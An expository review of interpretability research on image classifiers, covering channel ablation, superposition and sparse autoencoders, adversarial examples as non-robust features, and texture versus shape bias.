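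Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, got a similar result for overall performance but a different one for individual classes. They removed a channel that responds to beds from an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of places. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes of equal size, a 23-point loss in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points, so it is easy to miss in the average.

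More than half of the channels in the last convolutional layer resembled the bed channel in that removing any one of them lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. Removing a waterfall channel lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. Removing a more selective channel tended to do more damage to the class it affected most, even though selectivity was a poor guide to overall damage.

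In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) extended this to groups of channels in a VGG-16 trained on the same 365 classes. They used training pictures to rank the 512 channels in the last convolutional layer by their importance to "ski resort", then removed channels and measured the effect on separate pictures. The top four channels responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees.

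| Channels removed | Ski resort or not (chance is 50%) | All 365 classes (chance is 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 4 most important | 64.0% | not given |
| 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| 492 least important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The network could recognize a ski resort nearly as well using only the 20 most important channels, but did little better than guessing when those 20 were removed. The pattern was similar across all 365 classes. On average, removing a class's top 20 channels reduced accuracy on the two-way test to 53.0%, while keeping only those 20 reduced accuracy by 3.6 points. Channels that mattered to many classes also matched named concepts better than channels that mattered to one class or none.

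Not every network depends so heavily on a few channels. The ResNet-50 that Wong and colleagues trained on ten kinds of scenes lost only about two points of accuracy without the ten largest weights for each class. However, that test removed a smaller share of the features, and only from the last layer's sum for each class.

*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) argues that ablation can show whether a finished network uses a selective neuron, but not whether the network needed to learn one. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalizing class selectivity during training. Networks could do well with less selectivity, and some were more robust to damaged pictures.

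This weakens the idea that accurate classifiers must have neurons for particular classes. It is weaker evidence about whether people can read the neurons in an ordinary classifier. A curve detector responds to pictures from many classes, so its class selectivity may be low even though its function is clear. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity for classes, not for features.

### Automating the search, and how much people have read

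Tracing a circuit by hand is slow, so researchers have tried to automate it. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) prune a network by removing the filters that contribute least to a chosen channel, and measure how well the remaining ones reproduce that channel's activations. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, start with a few example pictures of a concept, trace which neurons depend on one another from layer to layer, and then intervene on the resulting circuit to check that it affects the network's output. *Certified Circuits* (February 2026) addresses whether the search still selects the same neurons after small changes to the set of example pictures.

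These methods identify which parts of a network matter for a given feature or concept, but a person still has to describe what those parts represent.

The most detailed manual survey covers the 1,056 neurons in the first five layers of InceptionV1. The researchers sorted them into families, such as edge, curve, color and fur detectors, but had low confidence in some of the families. They studied some neurons for months and others for only a few minutes.

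In the 2020 talk, Olah estimated that the team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", including about 80% of those in the first five layers. These figures imply that the team understood only about a quarter of the neurons in the rest of the network. They are the team's own judgments, not test results. Describing a neuron also doesn't explain all the weights into and out of it. Olah said that nobody yet fully understood any network of realistic size.

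## The view that neurons hold mixtures that must first be separated

Some neurons in InceptionV1 are hard to describe because they are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. For example, one channel in module 4e responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A positive weight from this channel to a later one could help the later channel detect cats, cars or both.

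One explanation is that single neurons are the wrong units to interpret. The network may represent each feature as a direction that combines several neurons, with each neuron contributing to several features. Anyone trying to read the network would then have to find those directions before interpreting the weights.

Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several features, even when a layer has enough neurons to give each feature its own. For example, if two neurons hold the sum and the difference of two features, both are polysemantic, but weighted sums of their activations can still recover the features exactly. In *superposition*, a layer represents more features than it has neurons, so the features' directions must overlap and no set of weighted sums can recover them all exactly. Because polysemantic neurons can occur in either case, *Feature Superposition in Neural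 Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the overlap between directions and by how well a decoder can recover the features.

### Why overlapping directions can work

A layer has a limited number of neurons, but a classifier might benefit from detecting thousands of features in pictures. Most of these features are rare. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that most positions in a picture don't contain a dog head, a curve or even a horizontal edge. Only a few features would therefore be active at any one position.

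Geometry also helps, because a space with 1,024 dimensions has room for only 1,024 perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random directions in this space is typically about 0.03 in magnitude, so a reading of one feature includes only about 3% of the other.

The smallest useful example has two neurons and three features, A, B and C. For simplicity, the neurons can have negative activations. We give the features directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another:

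```
A = (1, 0)      B = (−0.5, 0.87)      C = (−0.5, −0.87)
```

The layer's activations are the sum of the directions of the active features. To read a feature, we multiply each activation by the matching entry in the feature's direction, add up the products, and apply ReLU.

| Active features | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
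| A, B and C | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one active feature, the overlap produces only negative errors, and ReLU removes them. With two, each active feature is read as 0.5 instead of 1. With all three, the directions cancel, and the layer is in the same state as when no feature is active.

Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often the features occur together. Suppose each feature is active independently with probability *p* and has the value 1 when active. The alternative is to give A and B a neuron each, drop C and always guess its average value, *p*. The average squared errors are

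```
three overlapping features:   1.5p² + 1.5p³
two features, C dropped:      p − p²
```

When each feature is active 10% of the time, overlapping produces an error of 0.0165, compared with 0.09 for dropping C. When each is active half the time, overlapping produces the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.25. The two errors are equal when each feature is active one third of the time. Without the ReLU, overlapping would produce a larger error than dropping C at any frequency.

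### What the toy models learned

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to see whether they would find such arrangements. Each network received a list of made-up feature values *x*, passed it through a layer *h* with fewer dimensions, and tried to rebuild the list:

```
h    = W x
x'   = ReLU( Wᵀ h + b )
loss = Σ I_i · (x_i − x'_i)²
```

Each feature was 0 with a chosen probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The constants *I* made some features more important than others. Because the researchers invented the features, they could check which direction each one received, which nobody can do in a real classifier.

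In one experiment, a network had five features to represent in a layer with two dimensions. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important and dropped the other three. When each was zero 80% of the time, it represented four, as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was zero 90% of the time, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never represented more features than the layer had dimensions.

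An opposite pair stores two features in one dimension as x1 − x2. The result is positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is. This method fails only when both are active. Shi and colleagues report that a ReLU decoder can recover almost all the variation in two such features if they are rare enough, while any linear decoder misses at least half of it.

In a pentagon, neighboring directions are only 72 degrees apart, so each active feature adds 0.31 to its neighbors' readings. ReLU alone doesn't remove this error because it is positive. The trained networks learned a negative bias, which pushes small readings below zero, and slightly longer directions to compensate for the bias. But the bias also shrinks or removes weak but real activations.

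Features that occurred together tended to get perpendicular directions, while those that never did tended to get opposite ones. If classifiers behave the same way, it makes some sense for cat faces and car fronts to share a channel, because a picture rarely has both in the same place.

These networks had no ReLU in the middle layer, so nothing tied the features to single neurons. When Elhage and colleagues added one, features began to line up with neurons. In a network with ten features and five neurons, every neuron represented a single feature if the features were active at least half the time. If they were active 5% to 8% of the time, every neuron represented a mixture. At rates in between, the layer had both kinds of neuron. The alignment between features and neurons fits the evidence from Network Dissection that single neurons are special.

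The researchers also trained networks to compute the absolute value of each feature. The exact method takes two neurons per feature, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), so 40 neurons can handle only 20 features exactly. With 100 sparse features, the networks learned to share neurons and compute approximate answers for more than 20. Many neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others. The pictures that activate such a neuron most strongly would share one feature, while its weaker activations would come from a mix of features. Superposition could therefore explain some of the weak activations of InceptionV1's curve channel 379.

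Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic results, which establish that small networks use superposition when features are sparse. But Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear what carries over to real networks. They suggest superposition could explain why polysemantic neurons are more common in InceptionV1's later layers, where features are rarer, and might make networks easier to fool. Superposition depends on training settings as well as the data. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), which uses a similar toy model with 1,000 features, changing the weight decay changed the degree of superposition.

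### How a sparse autoencoder works

One way to avoid superposition is to train networks that don't use it, for example by penalizing activations. This worked in the toy models but raised their loss. Most researchers instead leave the network as it is and estimate the feature directions from its activations, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This second network takes the list of activations *x* at one position and computes

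```
z  = ReLU( E x + b )        strengths of the dictionary items
x̂  = D z + d                rebuilt activations
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ|z|
```

Training adjusts *E*, *D*, *b* and *d* while the classifier's weights stay fixed. The squared term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the penalty λ pushes most strengths to zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one dictionary item.

The user chooses the size of the dictionary, which is usually several times the number of neurons and sometimes much more. The user controls how many items are active at once, either indirectly through λ or directly with a "TopK" design, which keeps the *k* largest strengths and sets the others to zero. For example, *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 items, of which 16 are active at a time, for a ResNet-18.

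For each list of activations, the autoencoder returns the few active items and their strengths. It doesn't name the items, so people still have to study each one as they would a channel.

### Splitting InceptionV1's early neurons

For *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on the same five early layers that Olah and colleagues had surveyed neuron by neuron. Each autoencoder learned a dictionary with two to eight items per neuron. In module 3b, Gorton used only the 5×5 branch, whose 96 channels yielded 768 items. To avoid judging items only by their strongest activations, Gorton looked at pictures from ten evenly spaced activation levels between zero and each item's maximum.

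The additional curve detectors that fill the gaps between the known ones correspond to directions that combine several neurons, so even a careful survey of individual neurons would miss them. This matters because the known curve detectors are the best-studied neurons in the network.

Other items came from neurons that had seemed confusing in the survey. Neuron 44 in the second convolutional layer had no category. The autoencoder split it into items for brightness gradients at several angles, color contrasts and more complex striped patterns. Neuron 376 in module 3b responds to boundaries, especially ones with fur on one side. The autoencoder split it into a general boundary detector and a detector for boundaries with fur.

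Neuron 359 in module 3b responds to curves at two very different orientations. An autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and a third that responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a fault of the autoencoder and trained two more autoencoders with larger penalties. As the penalty rose, the maximum activation fell for the double-curve feature and rose for the two single-curve features. This supports Gorton's suspicion, but it also means that the list of features depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

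In a later experiment, Gorton trained an autoencoder on all four branches of module 3b. Even the feature most specialized to the 5×5 branch had only about 80% of its positive weight there, so an autoencoder trained on a single branch misses part of many features. Gorton presents all these results as examples, not a systematic comparison. They show that an autoencoder can clarify some neurons, but they don't show how many.

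### Splitting neurons by their inputs, and clustering directions

We can also split a neuron by looking at which of its inputs activate it. Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024) assume in *PURE* that a polysemantic neuron has a different circuit for each of its features. Suppose a neuron responds to mazes and hairy dogs because it receives input from a line detector and a fur detector. The line detector might contribute 4 and the fur detector 0 for a maze, and the reverse for a dog. The neuron's activation is 4 in both cases, but the contributions are easy to tell apart.

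The researchers applied this idea to the last layer before the class scores in three ResNets trained on ImageNet. For each neuron in that layer, they took the 100 pictures that activated it most. They estimated the contribution of each lower-layer neuron by multiplying its activation by the slope of the upper neuron's activation with respect to it. They then sorted the pictures into two groups, so that pictures in the same group had similar contributions. Each group defines a "virtual neuron", and a new picture goes to whichever group it resembles more.

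The pictures that activate one neuron in ResNet-50 split into two groups, lipstick and boars. The researchers used CLIP, the network that matches pictures with captions, to measure how similar the pictures in each group were. Grouping pictures by contributions to the neuron separated them better than grouping them by the layer's activations. The researchers suggest this is because the activations reflect everything in a picture, including airplanes or boats that have nothing to do with the neuron.

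The method always produces the number of groups the user asks for, even if the neuron has only one feature. It uses only the pictures that activate each neuron most strongly, so it doesn't show whether weaker activations belong to the same features. Dreyer and colleagues also acknowledge that using CLIP in place of human judgment is a limit.

Clustering can also find new directions for a whole layer. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) grouped pictures by the activations they produced in an early layer of a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, and used the center of each group as a direction. They scored each direction by how similar the five pictures that activated it most looked, using a measure that agreed fairly well with people's judgments of neurons in early layers.

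The cluster directions scored higher than the layer's 256 neurons. They also scored slightly higher than the directions from a sparse autoencoder, averaging −0.0159 compared with the autoencoder's −0.0188, in arbitrary units. This suggests that single neurons weren't the most interpretable directions in this layer, but it isn't strong evidence of superposition. 128 directions worked about as well as 512, so the result doesn't require more features than neurons. A gap between clusters and neurons also appeared in untrained networks, so at least part of it may come from the pictures or the network's design.

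### Results from newer image models

The most direct recent comparison of neurons with dictionary items is in an appendix to *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026). They studied one middle layer of a large convolutional version of DINOv3, a vision network trained without labels. They randomly chose 100 neurons and 100 items from a transcoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder, and used an image generator to make four realistic pictures that strongly activate each one. GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, rated the clarity of the concept shared by each set of four pictures on a scale from 1 to 4.

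| | Average score | Share scoring above 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | 2.24 | 28% |
| 100 dictionary items | 2.90 | 74% |

The difference is large, but Zhou and colleagues call the test a pilot. It had a single AI rater, and the pictures were synthetic, so a unit could score low because the generator depicted its feature poorly. The score also measures whether four strong examples look alike, not whether a description predicts weaker activations. In another part of the study, four people rated dictionary items at about 2.9 on average, but their individual averages ranged from 2.31 to 3.57, and they didn't rate neurons.

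Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, used a more demanding test. They divided pictures into a grid and had a model caption every patch. A language model was given the captions and an item's activations for five pictures, and proposed a description of the item. A language model then used this description to predict the item's activation on every patch of ten other pictures, five that activated the item strongly and five random ones. The score was the correlation between predicted and actual activations, so it comes close to measuring whether the item is legible.

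They calculated this score for autoencoders trained on several vision models and compared it with common quality measures, such as reconstruction accuracy, the number of active items and the overlap between directions. The common measures didn't correlate with the score or with one another. We therefore can't assume that a dictionary with accurate reconstructions and few active items is easy for people to understand.

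Measures designed for interpretability have problems too. A popular one uses a separate vision network to measure how similar the pictures that activate an item are to one another. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports that the score depends strongly on which network is used, and that some networks inflate it.

### Objections to sparse autoencoders

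A dictionary never rebuilds the activations perfectly. Zhou and colleagues stopped training theirs when it explained 85% of the variance. The network's next layer also receives the 15% that the dictionary leaves out.

Even the part of the activations that a dictionary rebuilds may be built from the wrong features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with artificial activations that combined 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. Four kinds of autoencoder were trained, each with as many dictionary items as there were features. When some features were much rarer than others, all four autoencoders explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

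When every feature was equally frequent, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while the other three recovered almost none, so better training methods may solve some of the problem. For now, an incomplete dictionary can provide good evidence that a network has a certain curve detector, but it can't show that a network has no feature for a hospital's logo in the corner of an X-ray.

Another objection is that the results aren't stable. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues that similar functional behavior doesn't guarantee reproducible features. This complicates ablation, because removing a feature from one autoencoder may have no exact equivalent in another. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) addresses this problem. Researchers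 can train several autoencoders and put more trust in features that recur, but those features could still reflect a bias that all the autoencoders share.

The penalty is one source of bias. In the three-feature example, A and B together produce the activations (0.5, 0.87). Reconstructing these from the true directions takes both items at strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ, whereas a single extra item pointing straight at (0.5, 0.87) would bring the penalty down to λ. If A and B often occur together, training can therefore favor an item for the pair, even though the network represents them separately.

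The opposite can also happen in *feature splitting*, where several dictionary items share what the network represents as one feature. A feature for dogs might become separate items for different breeds, and a larger dictionary might divide it further. It can be hard to say which division is right. A curve, for example, can have any orientation, so a dictionary could have ten curve items or a hundred. The items that fill the gaps between InceptionV1's curve channels are real directions that respond to curves, but their number may depend partly on the dictionary.

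Elhage and colleagues offer a working definition that would settle such cases in principle. They define a feature as a property to which a large enough network would reliably dedicate a neuron, but for most networks nobody has a larger version to check. A reasonable reply is that the right amount of detail depends on the purpose, just as a map can show either streets or countries. On this view a dictionary is useful, but we can't treat it as the network's one true list of features.

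### Random networks that look interpretable

The most troubling objection is that sparse autoencoders can seem to work even on networks that have learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model described each feature the autoencoders found, then used the description to identify text that activates the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones.

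Korznikov and colleagues instead randomized parts of the autoencoder, either fixing them at random values or keeping them close to those values, and then applied it to a trained language model. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, while fully trained autoencoders scored 0.90. On a test of editing the model's behavior, they scored 0.73 and 0.72, respectively.

Both studies show that a high average score is weak evidence that a dictionary has found what a network learned, but they don't show that the dictionaries are meaningless. Items from the random networks tended to respond to a single word or piece of a word at every depth, while items from later layers of the trained networks responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect if they were more abstract. The random networks may preserve patterns that exist in text, and the autoencoders may describe those patterns correctly.

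The semi-random autoencoders also had more freedom than "close to random" suggests. In one version, each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Such a direction can still have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a real feature perpendicular to its start, which is far above chance in a space with thousands of dimensions.

These results come from language models, and image models could behave differently. Still, the gap that Klindt and colleagues found in untrained networks suggests that researchers should run the same check on image models. They could train an autoencoder on a copy of InceptionV1 with random weights and count how many of the autoencoder's items look like clear features.

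### What separated features leave unexplained

Perfect dictionaries for modules 3a and 3b would show which features are active in each module, but not how the network computes the later features from the earlier ones. With eight items per neuron, the 256 channels of 3a and the 480 channels of 3b would become 2,048 and 3,840 items. There would be about 7.9 million pairs of items, compared with 122,880 pairs of channels. Most pairs don't matter for a particular picture, because only a few items are active at once, but a description of the whole network has to cover them.

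We also can't always summarize the connection between two items with one number. For example, a neuron might compute ReLU(p + q − 1), where *p* and *q* are the strengths of two earlier items. If one has strength 1 and the other is absent, the output is 0. If both have strength 1, the output is 1. The effect of *p* therefore depends on *q*, and in a layer with superposition, it may also depend on unrelated items that share the same neuron.

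Some weights may exist only to correct errors from this sharing. In one of the toy networks that computed absolute values, a neuron served two features with unequal weights. For example, the incoming weights might be 2 and −0.5, and the outgoing weights 0.5 and 2. Each feature then affects its own output with a strength of 1. But the first feature also affects the second one's output with a strength of 2 × 2 = 4, while the second affects the first one's with a strength of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The network used another neuron to suppress the larger error. Someone who knew both features would still have to work out what that neuron was for.

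Storing features and computing with them are different tasks in theory, too. Shi and colleagues describe a result that, for certain families of logical problems, a network of fixed depth needs wider layers to compute every problem in the family than to just store the answers.

As with channels, the pictures that activate an item don't show whether the item affects the label. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a classifier for aircraft pictures, cites an earlier recommendation by Stevens and colleagues to intervene on items as well as look at the pictures that activate them.

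A sparse autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, while a transcoder addresses the computation more directly by predicting a step's output from its input. Each item has one direction that activates it and another that it adds to the output, so researchers can trace connections from item to item. However, the transcoder is a new network that imitates the original step, so it can give nearly the same output by a different method. If researchers replace several steps in a row, the errors can also build up.

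## The view that classifiers rely on features people do not use

Even a perfect list of a network's features would be hard to read if people had no concepts for them. A channel that responds to both cat faces and car fronts can be split into two parts that people recognize. But if a channel responds to a useful pattern of pixels too faint for people to notice in a photograph, no choice of neurons or directions will turn that pattern into something they can name.

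This view can explain why classifiers are hard to read only if ordinary pictures contain features that people do not use and trained networks rely on them. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples.

### Small changes that flip the label

An *adversarial example* is a picture that someone has altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues described such pictures in 2013, in the paper that also questioned whether single neurons are special.

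The usual way to make one resembles feature visualization. We start with a photograph and a wrong label, and use backpropagation to find how each pixel affects the loss for that label. Then we repeat two steps:

```
x ← x − η · ∂loss(x, wrong label)/∂x
if x is more than ε away from the original, pull it back to distance ε
```

Small changes to a picture can have a large effect because there are so many pixels. Near any given picture, a logit is roughly a weighted sum of 150,528 pixel values. Suppose every weight has a magnitude of 0.0001. Changing one value by 1, on the scale from 0 to 255, changes the logit by only 0.0001, but changing every value by 1 in the direction that raises the logit adds about 15, which is enough to change most decisions.

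This arithmetic doesn't explain why training produces such weights. They could be a flaw, or they could respond to something that helps the network classify ordinary pictures.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the weights respond to useful features. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does after the worst small change an attacker could make. Suppose a measure of ear shape averages 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can shift it by 0.1. It is robust, because cats still average at least 0.9 and dogs at most −0.9. A measure of fine fur patterns might average 0.3 for cats and −0.3 for dogs, while the same attacker can shift it by 0.5. This feature helps classify ordinary pictures, but the attacker can reverse its correlation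 with the label, so Ilyas and colleagues call it *non-robust*.

To test whether real pictures contain useful non-robust features, they built a new training set:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose a new label, such as "cat".
2. Alter the picture slightly until an ordinary trained network classifies it as a cat.
3. Add the altered picture to the new set with the label "cat".

The altered picture still looks like the original dog, so to a person the label is a mistake. In one version of the set, the researchers chose the new labels at random. In another, they gave all pictures of the same class the same wrong label. They then trained new networks on these sets and tested them on unaltered pictures with the correct labels.

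| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, labels from a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet sorts pictures from ImageNet into a few broad classes. On CIFAR-10, guessing would give 10%.

The fixed rule makes the test especially demanding. If every dog in training has the label "cat", a network that learns from the visible dog will label ordinary dogs as cats. Only the slight alterations connect the training pictures to the right labels. For the new network to do well on real cats, the alterations must contain patterns that also appear in real pictures of cats.

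In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they synthesized a new version that produced nearly the same final features in a network trained to resist small changes. They started each new version from an unrelated picture, so features that the network did not use no longer predicted the label. An ordinary network trained on the new pictures was accurate and also fairly resistant to attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures instead, a network trained on them was accurate but had almost no resistance.

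The idea also helps explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another. Networks trained on similar data probably learn similar non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with fixed-rule labels. Attacks on the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from that set.

"Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" concludes that as long as networks rely on features people do not use, explanations can't be both meaningful to people and faithful to the network. It also warns that visualization methods with built-in assumptions about natural pictures can hide predictive features. Some of the fine patterns that researchers suppress in feature visualization could be part of what a channel detects.

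### Bugs, features or interference

One reply, *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, asked whether the relabeled pictures merely pass on what the first network had learned, which is called distillation. Ilyas and colleagues answered that the experiment works even when the new network has a different design, so it can't be copying the first network's weights. They added that if the pictures pass on useful features, this is what they had claimed.

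*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) showed that some adversarial examples contain no useful features. Nakkiran attacked one ResNet-18 while requiring ten others to keep giving the correct label. With a limit on how much each pixel value could change, the attack fooled its target 98.6% of the time but fooled a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. A standard attack fooled the new network 52.1% of the time.

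Nakkiran then repeated the relabeling experiment with the fixed rule. Networks trained on the standard adversarial examples classified 23.7% of ordinary pictures correctly. Those trained on the new kind got 2.5%, well below chance, because they had learned to associate the visible content with the wrong labels.

Nakkiran also made a task with no non-robust features, in which a classifier had to tell nearly black pictures from nearly white ones. Some of the training labels were wrong, and Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted almost all the labels, including the wrong ones. A tiny alteration to a picture then changed the network's answer, even though a simple classifier could have withstood one 90 times as large. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed useful features were the only cause of adversarial examples. Their main finding still stands, but an adversarial example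 alone doesn't prove that a network has found a real pattern people can't see.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose another cause of adversarial examples. An attacker could exploit the overlap between features in superposition. If a feature overlaps with 1,000 others, with a cosine similarity of 0.1 to each, an attacker who raises each of the others by 0.01 adds 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1 to the first feature's reading, as if that feature were fully present. Ordinary pictures rarely activate so many overlapping features in the same harmful way.

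Gorton and Lewis trained small networks to represent 100 made-up features in 20 dimensions. Making the features rarer increased superposition, the overlap between features that share dimensions, and generally made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition. They could measure superposition only indirectly in ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet. Sparse autoencoders rebuilt the activations of attack-resistant networks more accurately, which suggests less overlap. A strong attack also raised the average number of active dictionary items in the last stage from 126 to 351, though a weaker attack raised it only to 128.

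This proposal is consistent with the relabeling result but leaves more hope for legibility. The alterations might look like noise because they combine tiny amounts of many unrelated features, each of which people could recognize on its own. If so, a good enough dictionary of those features could make the network readable.

The evidence is strongest in small networks. Shi and colleagues describe experiments from *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) in which attacks stopped working once a layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. Attacks also carried over between separately trained networks more often when correlations in the data led the networks to arrange their features in similar ways. This could explain why a new network can learn from another network's adversarial examples. But Shi and colleagues cite work by Bereska and others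 in which the estimated number of features sometimes rose as networks became more resistant to attacks. Nobody has directly changed superposition in a full-sized classifier to see how attacks change.

Some features that seem useless to people may be partly visible to them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses experiments in which people agreed with the machine's labels for two kinds of adversarial images at rates well above chance.

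### A cat with elephant skin

Networks may also differ from people in how they use features that both can detect. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this with *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. They made 1,280 of these with style transfer, which repaints one picture in the textures of another. In one example, a ResNet-50 labeled an image of a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant", with a probability of 63.9%.

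People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories, such as cat, clock and truck. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds. The researchers took the answers that matched either the shape or the texture and calculated the share that matched the shape.

| | Share of shape choices |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| InceptionV1 | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

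This large difference doesn't by itself make a network illegible, since people can recognize and name elephant skin. But they may give a channel the wrong name. For example, they may call a channel "elephant" because the photographs that activate it most all show elephants, when it might respond just as strongly to a cat-shaped patch of gray wrinkles.

Some later models choose shape much more often. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) reports a share of 87%, the highest for any vision model at the time. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) tested models that answer questions about pictures and found shares from 52.9% to 73.8%. Scale and language don't account for every improvement. Standard vision networks still mostly followed texture in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), while networks trained with language guidance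 shifted toward shape.

These percentages can mislead because they are ratios. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, point out that a model identifying 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one identifying 80% and 20%. The score can also rise because a model gets worse at textures. *FlexiViT* (2022) found that this was the main reason vision transformers with larger patches scored higher.

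People may have chosen shape in the original cue-conflict images partly because they couldn't tell what the texture was. When Kim and colleagues asked people to identify the textures in these images, the answers agreed much less than they did for shapes.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured how much networks rely on each cue by weakening one cue at a time. A preference between conflicting cues doesn't show how much a network relies on either in an ordinary picture. They smoothed away texture, removed color, or cut pictures into a grid and shuffled the pieces. A 3×3 grid disrupts an object's overall shape, while a 6×6 grid also breaks up its parts. The table shows how much of their original accuracy people and networks kept.

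| | Texture smoothed | Color removed | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97.9% | 99.9% | 96.5% | 76.3% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 79.5% | 92.4% | 83.2% | 27.6% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 86.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 61.8% |
| CLIP vision transformer | 94.9% | 98.4% | 95.9% | 75.8% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape, such as the outlines of parts, rather than on texture. Better training reduced the reliance on local shape without any change to the network's design. Networks trained on satellite images, however, relied more on texture.

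Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* that shuffling may destroy more information than smoothing. They used a fixed set of image statistics to estimate how much harder each alteration made it to separate the categories, then compared alterations that had similar effects. In these comparisons, all five of their convolutional networks relied more on texture than on shape.

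Matching the damage may not fully explain the reversal. Jiang and colleagues also altered the pictures differently, blurring them to remove texture and warping them to disrupt shape. Even before they matched the damage, blurring hurt four of the five networks more than warping did. Which cue networks rely on more therefore seems to depend on how researchers define and remove each one. A patch of overlapping feathers, for example, has both a texture and many small outlines.

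The ResNet-50 with basic training relied on this local detail, whatever we call it, much more than people did. CLIP matched people more closely, which suggests that not every accurate classifier relies on it so heavily.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut learning* occurs when a network relies on a feature that predicts the label in its training pictures but fails under other conditions. Geirhos and colleagues documented a case by repainting all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which keeps most shapes but makes texture useless as a clue. An ordinary ResNet-50 had the right label among its top five guesses for 92.9% of the original pictures but only 16.4% of the repainted ones.

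Part of this drop may come from how much the repainted pictures differ from the photographs the network was trained on. But the same design trained on the repainted pictures reached 79.0% on them and 82.6% on ordinary photographs, which were not in its training data. Its share of shape choices on the cue-conflict images was 81%. The design could learn to use shape, but ordinary training did little to encourage this.

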